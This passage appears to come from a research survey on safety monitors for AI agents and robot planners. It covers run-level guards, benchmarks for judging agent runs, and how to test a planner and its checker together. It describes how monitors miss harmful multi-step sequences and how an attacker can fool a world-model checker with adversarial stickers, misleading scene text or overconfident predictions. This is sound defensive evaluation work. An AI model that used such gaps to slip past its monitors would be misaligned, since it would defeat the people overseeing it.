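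Warning the agent worked better than stopping it. Compared with the most lenient stopping rule, warnings led to about as many successful tasks and half as many unsafe runs. After a warning, the agent can turn off the stove and carry on, which it can't do once the monitor has stopped it.

They report warning times only for a driving system that doesn't use a language model. At a threshold of 0.3, the monitor warned of the violation in all seven test scenarios and raised no false alarms. The longest warning came 15.84 seconds before the violation, but three of the seven came less than a second before. At 0.7, the longest warning rose to 38.66 seconds, but the monitor also raised the alarm in every safe case, so the longer warning is no use to a driver.

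In both tests, they learned each forecast from 30 runs. Their own formula requires at least 530 runs for a statistical guarantee on the household tasks, and more than 100 times that many for some of them. Even with enough runs, the guarantee wouldn't cover errors caused by a badly chosen set of facts. They compared the cost and convenience of their monitor with those of AgentSpec, which checks each action against hand-written rules, but didn't compare how many violations each catches.

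### Letting a model read the whole run

Facts and risk levels leave out most of what the agent has read and written. A language model can instead read the full history and use it to judge the next call. Mou, Xue and colleagues trained a guard that does this in *ToolSafe*, and Swaminathan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) adapted it in *SciTrace* for agents that do scientific research.

Before each tool call, the verifier prompts a language model to judge whether the original request is harmful, whether the call is dangerous in combination with earlier ones, and whether it is dangerous by itself. The verifier combines the answers into a score that determines whether the call goes ahead. When the verifier blocks a call, the model also suggests a safer alternative. In one biology task, an agent looked up the genome of a disease-causing microbe, searched for genes that make it resistant to antibiotics,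 and then requested protein structure predictions. An older monitor that checked each call separately had approved all three. The verifier blocked the third call and redirected the agent to a harmless organism.

Swaminathan and colleagues collected 80 runs like this one, in which the older monitor approved every call but GPT-4o judged the run as a whole unsafe. The verifier caught 63 of them, or 79%. With so few runs, the true rate could be from 69% to 86%. The verifier did best in biology and medicine (83%) and worst in information science (9 of 14, or 64%), where the danger is usually a data leak rather than a hazardous substance.

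The older monitor scores zero on these 80 runs because they were selected as the ones it missed. They therefore don't show how many dangerous runs the older monitor catches that the verifier would let through. They also don't show how often the verifier blocks harmless work, since a verifier that blocked every long chain of calls would catch all 80. There is some evidence that the verifier isn't this indiscriminate, because agents proposed much the same calls as before and the share of tasks they completed safely rose by 19.2 percentage points, while outright refusals rose by 5.9 points. But the main results don't include a false-alarm rate, and the benchmark is poorly suited to measuring one because it consists of risky tasks. Swaminathan and colleagues don't measure warning time either.

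The verifier also did better in a broader comparison on the same tasks. With the open model Qwen2.5-72B, 78.1% of tool calls were rated safe with the older monitor and 89.7% with the verifier. Adding a second component, which passes warnings from one stage of the research to the next, raised the share to 92.5%. The complete system takes 37% to 44% longer per run.

GPT-4o labeled the 80 runs as safe or unsafe, and its reliability varies by field. In an informal check on 60 tasks, its safety scores correlated with human ratings at about 0.81 in biology and chemistry, but only about 0.62 in physics and materials science. The verifier also uses the same language model as the agent it checks, so if that model lacks the information that two steps are dangerous together, neither the agent nor the verifier will detect the danger.

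The verifier and the older monitor have different instructions as well as different histories, so we can't attribute all 63 runs to the history. Dhodapkar and Pishori's experiment doesn't settle this either, because their judges received at most three earlier actions. Giving one model the same runs with and without the full history would separate the two effects. Even the full history of one run may be too short. Wu, Jia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety Does Not Compose* that a monitor that starts afresh with every run can miss harm that builds up across several.

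### Judging a finished run and finding the mistake

Agents can break rules and still reach a correct answer. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety*, by Liu, Yang and colleagues, describes runs that end correctly even though the agent opened files without permission or passed information to the wrong agent. Several 2026 benchmarks therefore test whether a model can judge a record of the whole run.

*HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) uses 596 runs with an average of 24 steps. Any mistakes the agent makes happen without an attack, for example when it sends private notes without confirming the recipient. Of these runs, 536 are synthetic. A language model wrote safe runs and then inserted one to three mistakes into some of them. Three people checked the results and kept only the runs they all accepted, which probably made the test easier by removing doubtful cases.

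The main score is F1, which is high only if a judge finds most of the risky cases and most of the cases it flags are risky. For whole runs, the score is the average of the F1 scores for safe and risky runs, on a scale of 0 to 100. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 80.3 on the synthetic runs, compared with 91.0 for trained people. Its scores imply that it flagged about 350 of the 400 risky runs and 33 of the 136 safe ones.

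Models did much worse at finding the mistake. Under the strict score, a judge had to flag a step within three steps of the mistake and name its type from a list of twelve. The best model in the main comparison, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 36.7, while people scored 73.2. The same model scored 37.9 in a separate run without extended reasoning. The best score rises to about 58 when only the position counts, so much of the difficulty lies in naming the type. But 58 is a modest result, because the allowed window covers up to seven steps of a 24-step run.

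A live monitor has only the part of the run completed so far. To imitate this, the researchers cut each risky run off just after the first mistake and mixed these with 400 pieces of safe runs. The top score fell to 64.4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 now flagged only about 161 of the 400 risky pieces, or 40%, although the mistake had already happened in all of them. It also flagged just 26 of the 400 safe pieces, so part of the drop came from a general tendency to flag less. Later steps often reveal a mistake through its consequences, but a monitor that waits for those steps is too late to prevent the harm.

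These results are for models from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and stronger ones have come out since. Rankings can also change with the data. ShieldAgent, a model built specifically to guard agents, scored 53 on the synthetic runs but tied for first with about 78 on the other 60 runs, which are based on audits of real office agents.

In *TraceSafe*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 20 guards on more than 1,000 runs covering 12 types of risk. General-purpose models consistently did better than specialised guards. A guard's score correlated strongly (0.79) with its skill with structured data, such as the format in which agents write tool calls, and hardly at all with how well it resists users who try to talk it out of its rules. Accuracy didn't fall as runs got longer, and guards detected risks better in later stages, when they had more of the agent's behaviour to examine.

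The two tests differ, so this result need not conflict with the poor results on partial runs. *DriftNet* (2026), a paper on detecting hidden malicious instructions, points out that each TraceSafe run has a risk inserted at exactly one step. A guard can often recognise such a step without connecting it to anything much earlier. The risky runs in HINTBench also contain at least one step that is wrong in itself. Both benchmarks therefore give little evidence about sequences like the payroll leak, in which every step is harmless alone. Of these data sets, only the 80 research runs consist entirely of sequences that had passed a per-step check.

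Tests of the agents themselves also give inconsistent results. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) ran twelve models on four benchmarks and found no evidence that the benchmarks ranked the models similarly. Agreement between the rankings was 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. The benchmarks cover different risks, so this may mean that a model can be safe in one respect and unsafe in another.

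### Deciding when to step in

A verdict on a finished run doesn't show when a monitor should have acted. *ATBench* (2026) labels each complete run as safe or unsafe but doesn't label single steps. *StepSafe* (2026) argues that guards need step labels. In its example, an agent handles personal data for a report it has permission to write. A guard that objects in the first two steps, when the agent reads the data, blocks the report.

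Recent work tries to train guards to distinguish unsafe runs from safe ones that resemble them. *StepGuard* (2026) generates an artificial run with a known first unsafe action, then rewrites it from that action onward. In one version the agent refuses, and in another it notices the risk and continues safely. *StepGuard* also adds a harmless run that uses the same tools. A guard trained on this group can't succeed by flagging particular tools or everything that precedes an unsafe action. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) instead calculates a score for the run from a language model's internal states, without asking for a written verdict.

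Better training can't remove the difficulty altogether. Suppose one office agent opens the payroll file to prepare a report for the head of personnel, and another opens it and later emails the salaries to everyone. If the monitor's record of both is the same up to that point, an alarm there would block the report as well as the leak. If the monitor waits until the agent proposes the email, it can check the recipient and the text, and still prevent the leak if it does so before the agent sends the email. A robot that needs nine metres to stop has to be warned earlier, but for an office agent, a reliable check just before an irreversible action may be more useful than a warning several steps ahead.

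## How should a planner and its safety checker be tested before they are trusted?

Testers should run the planner and its safety checker together, with as much search as the planner will have in operation, and examine the plans it picks. The checker's average accuracy on a set of test plans is a poor guide to how the pair will behave, because the planner's search can find the few hazardous plans that the checker misses.

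### A good checker behind a search

Suppose 1% of a planner's candidates are hazardous, and the checker misses 5% of those and never blocks a safe plan. Its verdicts are then right for 99.95% of candidates, which sounds excellent until one notices that approving everything would be right for 99%. One candidate in 2,000 is a hazardous plan that passes. In a set of 300 independent candidates, the chance of at least one such plan is

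1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.05)³⁰⁰ ≈ 14%.

How much this matters depends on the scores. If they are unrelated to the hazard, the planner picks a plan with a hazard the checker missed about once in 2,000 choices. If the planner scores such plans highly, perhaps because they cut a corner that safe plans go around, it picks one whenever the set contains one, which is 14% of the time. That is about 280 times as often with the same checker. With ten such choices on each trip, the planner would pick at least one of these plans on 78% of trips.

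The candidate plans a real planner generates aren't independent. In the cross-entropy method, one hazardous plan that scores well and gets past the checker can lead to dozens more like it in the next round. Misses may also cluster in a few places, such as one staircase, in which case most sets of candidates contain none.

To bring the 14% down to 0.1%, the checker could miss only about one hazardous plan in 3,000. By the rule of three, showing this would require the checker to catch all of about 9,000 independent hazardous test plans. A tester who drew plans at random would need about 900,000 to find that many hazardous ones.

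A checker can also do worse on a planner's own proposals than on prepared test cases. *WAtcher* (Shan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents a checker for robot arms that examines a proposed sequence of 16 movements, together with a predicted image of the result, and either lets the sequence run or makes the arm retreat. It caught 84.2% of the hazards in test data made mostly by disturbing expert demonstrations, but only 74.0% of those in sequences that the robot's own policy proposed. The four other checkers in the comparison also did worse on the policy's proposals. Only 96 of these proposals were hazardous, so the size of the drop is uncertain. The gap could be wider for a planner that searches through thousands of candidate sequences, since this policy doesn't compare candidates.

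Accuracy is similarly misleading for software agents. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had seven language models forecast whether recorded runs would become risky. Several models caught a sharply lower share of risky cases beyond the first step, but their overall accuracy stayed fairly stable because most steps were harmless.

### Trying out the plans that the planner picks

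The most direct test is to run the planner's top-ranked plan from many starting states, in an independent simulator or at a test site where nobody can get hurt. In the worst case of the example above, 100 such trials would expose about 14 hazards, while a random sample of 100 approved plans would have a 5% chance of containing any.

The random sample is still useful because it gives the rate of missed hazards before any selection. If missed hazards are much more common among the top-ranked plans than in this sample, the search is favouring plans that contain them.

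A tester should then repeat the trials with different amounts of search. In the example, the chance that a set contains a missed hazard is 0.5% with 10 candidates, 14% with 300 and 99% with 9,000. The decline on the Wall task also appeared only in longer searches. It makes sense to include trials with somewhat more search than intended, in case someone later installs a faster computer.

Wang and colleagues, in their survey of world-model safety, also note that a planner may leave safe plans out of its candidate set. Ranking the candidates perfectly doesn't help if they are all unsafe, so testers should count how often the set includes a known safe plan and record what the system does when the checker blocks every candidate.

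A checker can reduce accidents just by stopping the robot often, so fewer accidents don't prove that it recognises danger. Shan and colleagues controlled for this by also testing random blocking, which stopped proposals as often as their checker did. Hazards occurred in 39 of 160 simulated trials without a checker, 35 with random blocking and 13 with the checker. Hazards still occurred in 5 trials with a perfect detector, perhaps because a retreat can itself go wrong. They also staged dangerous situations on a real robot arm and had two observers count the hazards from video without knowing whether the checker was on. The count fell from 43 in 60 runs without the checker to 6 with it.

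Zhao and colleagues tried a harsher control on an agent doing digital office work by inverting the forecasts its guard used to block risky actions. With the original forecasts, the guard raised the agent's safety score from 76.8 to 85.1 out of 100. With the inverted forecasts, the score rose further, to 90.1, but task completion fell from 82.4 to 13.7. A test that measured only safety would therefore have ranked the inverted forecasts higher.

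### Is the order right near the top?

In the earlier staircase example, the world model ordered 99.3% of all pairs of routes correctly, and its ranking had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the true one. Yet it ranked the only route with the fall first instead of last.

A test of the ranking therefore has to concentrate on the top. Wang and colleagues recommend running a fixed set of candidates from the same starting state through both the learned model and an independent reference, then computing the selection regret,

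U(τ*) − U(τ̂).

Here U is the value of an outcome according to the reference, τ* is the best feasible candidate and τ̂ is the one the model picked. If the fastest safe route takes 60 seconds, the regret in the staircase example is 1,050 − 60 = 990 seconds. They also recommend counting the hazardous plans among the few the model ranks highest, and recording which plans it wrongly classed as safe or unsafe.

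Some studies already make such comparisons. *MA-WAM* (2026), on planning for several agents at once, restores the simulator to the same state and carries out all eight candidates that the planner compared. Across five settings, the model put between 58% and 74% of pairs in the right order, where guessing would give 50%. *Relational Learning as World Modeling* (2026) uses 64 sequences of three actions and adds a control that ranks them by cost alone, as if the actions changed nothing. If a model can't beat this control, its predictions aren't improving the choice.

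The second study divides the regret by the gap between the best and worst candidates. This makes regret comparable across sets of candidates, but it hides how serious a mistake is. Picking the worst candidate gives a regret of 1 whether the mistake causes a two-second delay or a fall down the stairs, so hazards need to be counted separately.

When the planner chooses a bad plan, the tester also needs to know whether it scored the candidates badly or had no good ones to choose from. Alrasheed and colleagues had a learned critic and a simulator critic with access to the true state each choose among eight candidates. If even a simulator critic like this chooses badly, the planner may need better candidates rather than a better world model.

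### Predicted safe but actually unsafe

Testers should log each plan's predicted outcome, the checker's verdict and what happened when the plan was carried out. In their survey of attacks on robots with world models, Liu and colleagues want testers to use such logs to count the cases that were "predicted safe but actually unsafe". They treat the rate of these cases as the main measure of a checker that relies on a world model, alongside its confidence and the share of dangerous plans it stops.

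The three entries also help locate a fault. If the model predicted a clear path and the robot hit a door, the prediction was wrong. If the model predicted the collision and the checker approved the plan, the rule or the threshold is at fault. If the checker blocked the plan and the robot moved regardless, the fault is somewhere between the checker's verdict and the motors.

A report should give both the share of hazardous sequences the checker catches and the share of approved sequences that are hazardous, because the first describes the checker and the second the risk of acting on its approval. The results of Shan and colleagues imply that about 6.6% of the sequences their checker approved in the prepared test data were hazardous, compared with about 1.7% of those it approved among the policy's own proposals. The rate was lower for the policy's proposals, even though the checker caught a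 smaller share of the hazards there, because only 6% of those proposals were hazardous, compared with 30% of the test data.

A log from normal operation also lacks outcomes for blocked plans, since nobody carried them out, so testers can't use it to tell how many were harmless. A simulator can supply the missing outcomes. Shan and colleagues replayed every proposal from a set of simulated trials and found that the checker had rejected 82.0% of the hazardous proposals and 5.3% of the safe ones.

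Someone also has to decide what counts as unsafe. In the same study, two people who watched 300 recordings agreed with the automatic labels 95.7% of the time. Most disagreements were about light, grazing contacts, so the labels are probably more reliable for serious accidents. But with this much disagreement, the labels couldn't establish a miss rate as low as one in 3,000.

The logged outcome also has to cover the rest of the run. Zhao and colleagues first carried out each proposed action in an isolated copy of the environment and used the real results in place of forecasts. The agent's safety score was 84.7, about the same as with ordinary forecasts, and violations still occurred later in the runs. A log that stopped after each verified action would have missed those later violations.

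### Four ways to mislead a checker

Liu and colleagues describe how an attacker can mislead a checker that relies on a world model by targeting its observations, dynamics, rules or uncertainty. In their example, a robot proposes to move towards an object on a path that crosses a glass door. Near the door, someone has put a specially designed sticker that corrupts the camera's view. The checker's world model therefore starts from a scene with no obstacle and predicts that the next three seconds will be clear, so the checker approves the movement without anyone having tampered with it.

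The same door can illustrate the other three. The dynamics may be at fault if the model represents the door correctly but underestimates how far the robot slides on a polished floor. Or the checker may take some of its rules from text in the scene, such as a wall notice saying to treat all doors in this wing as open. It then predicts the contact correctly but permits it. Finally, the model may not have been trained on glass doors but still predict a low risk with high confidence, so the predicted risk stays below the threshold at which the robot would slow down or call for help.

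These faults need different tests. Testers can check the observations by moving the sticker, changing the lighting and comparing the camera with another kind of sensor. An ultrasonic sensor would suit this door better than a laser scanner, whose beam can pass through clear glass. Testers can check the dynamics by varying the floor, the load and the braking delay beyond the range in the training data. They can check the rules by planting misleading instructions in the scene.

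Testing the checker's uncertainty estimates takes more data. If the checker gives each plan in a set a 1% risk of harm, about 1% of those plans should end in harm, and this also has to hold for plans involving glass doors when they are tested separately. Wang and colleagues warn that a good average across all states can hide severe overconfidence in the rare hazardous ones.

Liu and colleagues also advise against averaging results over a fixed list of disturbances. An attacker looks for the position, layout and lighting in which the checker fails, so the tester should search for these conditions too. The tester should attack the checker directly, because it may be easier to fool than the planner it supervises.

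### When planner and checker share their errors

The 14% in the first example is correct only if the checker misses 5% of the hazards that the planner wrongly rates highly, the same share that it misses of hazards in general. This is unlikely if both use the same world model. If the model leaves out the fall at the top of the stairs, the planner rates a route that leads there highly, and the checker approves it for the same reason. In the extreme case, the checker misses every hazard that the planner wrongly rates highly. If these hazards make up the same 1% of candidates, the chance that a set of 300 contains at least one missed hazard rises from 14% to 95%.

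A second model, like an ensemble, doesn't solve this if it learns from the same data. Wang and colleagues give the same warning about shared cameras, maps and latent states. It also applies to the test, because a simulator built from a floor plan that omits the staircase would show the route as safe.

A tester can measure the overlap by computing the checker's miss rate on only the hazardous plans that the planner ranked highly. If the checker misses 5% of all hazardous plans but 60% of these, 60% is the rate to use in the calculation.

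One result seems to favour sharing a predictor between the policy and its checker. Shan and colleagues gave their checker predicted images from either the policy's own predictor or a separate world model. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on hazardous and safe sequences, was 89.7% with the shared predictor and 87.6% with the separate one. But the separate model started as a copy of the policy's predictor and learned from the same demonstrations, so it was hardly independent. The comparison also measures average accuracy, which can improve even as the checker's remaining errors overlap more with the policy's. The result is a good argument for reusing a predictor that works well, but it does not show how much reuse weakens the checker's protection.

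Two checkers that work differently are less likely to miss the same hazards. In 400 simulated trials, the same researchers compared their learned checker with a geometric one that used the exact shapes of the objects. The geometric checker cut collisions and other unwanted contacts from 52 to 11, but it cut dropped objects and similar failures only from 56 to 49, because you can't tell from a cup's shape whether it is slipping. The learned checker cut drops and similar failures to 25. It left about 43 hazardous trials in total, which implies about 18 with unwanted contacts, compared with 11 for the geometric checker. A designer could reasonably use both.

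### Have later studies filled the gaps?

In their 2026 survey, Wang and colleagues found no established protocol for comparing a model's ranking of candidates with independently judged outcomes. In another survey that year, Liu and colleagues found no public benchmark with logs that combine predicted risk, the checker's decision and the executed outcome. Other work has filled part of each gap.

A method for testing rankings is emerging but is not yet standard. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), another survey, recommends trying different actions from the same starting state and giving every method the same candidates and decision budget. The two ranking studies above follow much of this advice, but they differ in their measures and number of candidates, and both score reward rather than harm. *Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (2026) counts only four benchmarks that follow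 predictions through to executed actions.

*WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides a public set of 335 recordings from two kinds of robot and from human hands, each paired with the exact movements that produced it. Many of the recordings show failures, so the set can expose a model that predicts a firm grip on a piece of fruit when the real gripper missed it. It scores the predictions themselves, but doesn't compare the outcomes of alternative plans from the same state, because each recording follows one sequence of movements. It also contains no verdicts from a safety checker.

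The 300-question benchmark from Shan and colleagues is the closest match to the missing logs. Each question describes a scene and a proposed sequence of movements, and Shan and colleagues found the right answer by running the sequence in a simulator. Of the 200 safe questions, 101 have the same scene as a hazardous question and differ only in the movements. Anyone can add a checker's verdicts to the benchmark and count how many hazardous sequences the checker approved.

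Testing a checker on near-identical versions of a question is a good way to find out whether it has learned the wrong cue. In one group of questions, a robot makes the same cut with a knife, and only the position of a person's hand decides whether the cut is dangerous. Of ten general-purpose AI models, eight caught every dangerous cut, but seven of those eight also flagged at least 86% of the harmless ones because they were reacting to the knife.

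The benchmark covers only about a second of movement, and most of its sequences are expert movements that the researchers altered. None was selected by a search through thousands of candidates. The benchmark can therefore be used to measure a checker's false-approval rate on prepared cases, but not on plans that a planner selects. Measuring that rate would require the planner's full ranked list at several search budgets, with the checker's verdict and the outcome for every candidate.
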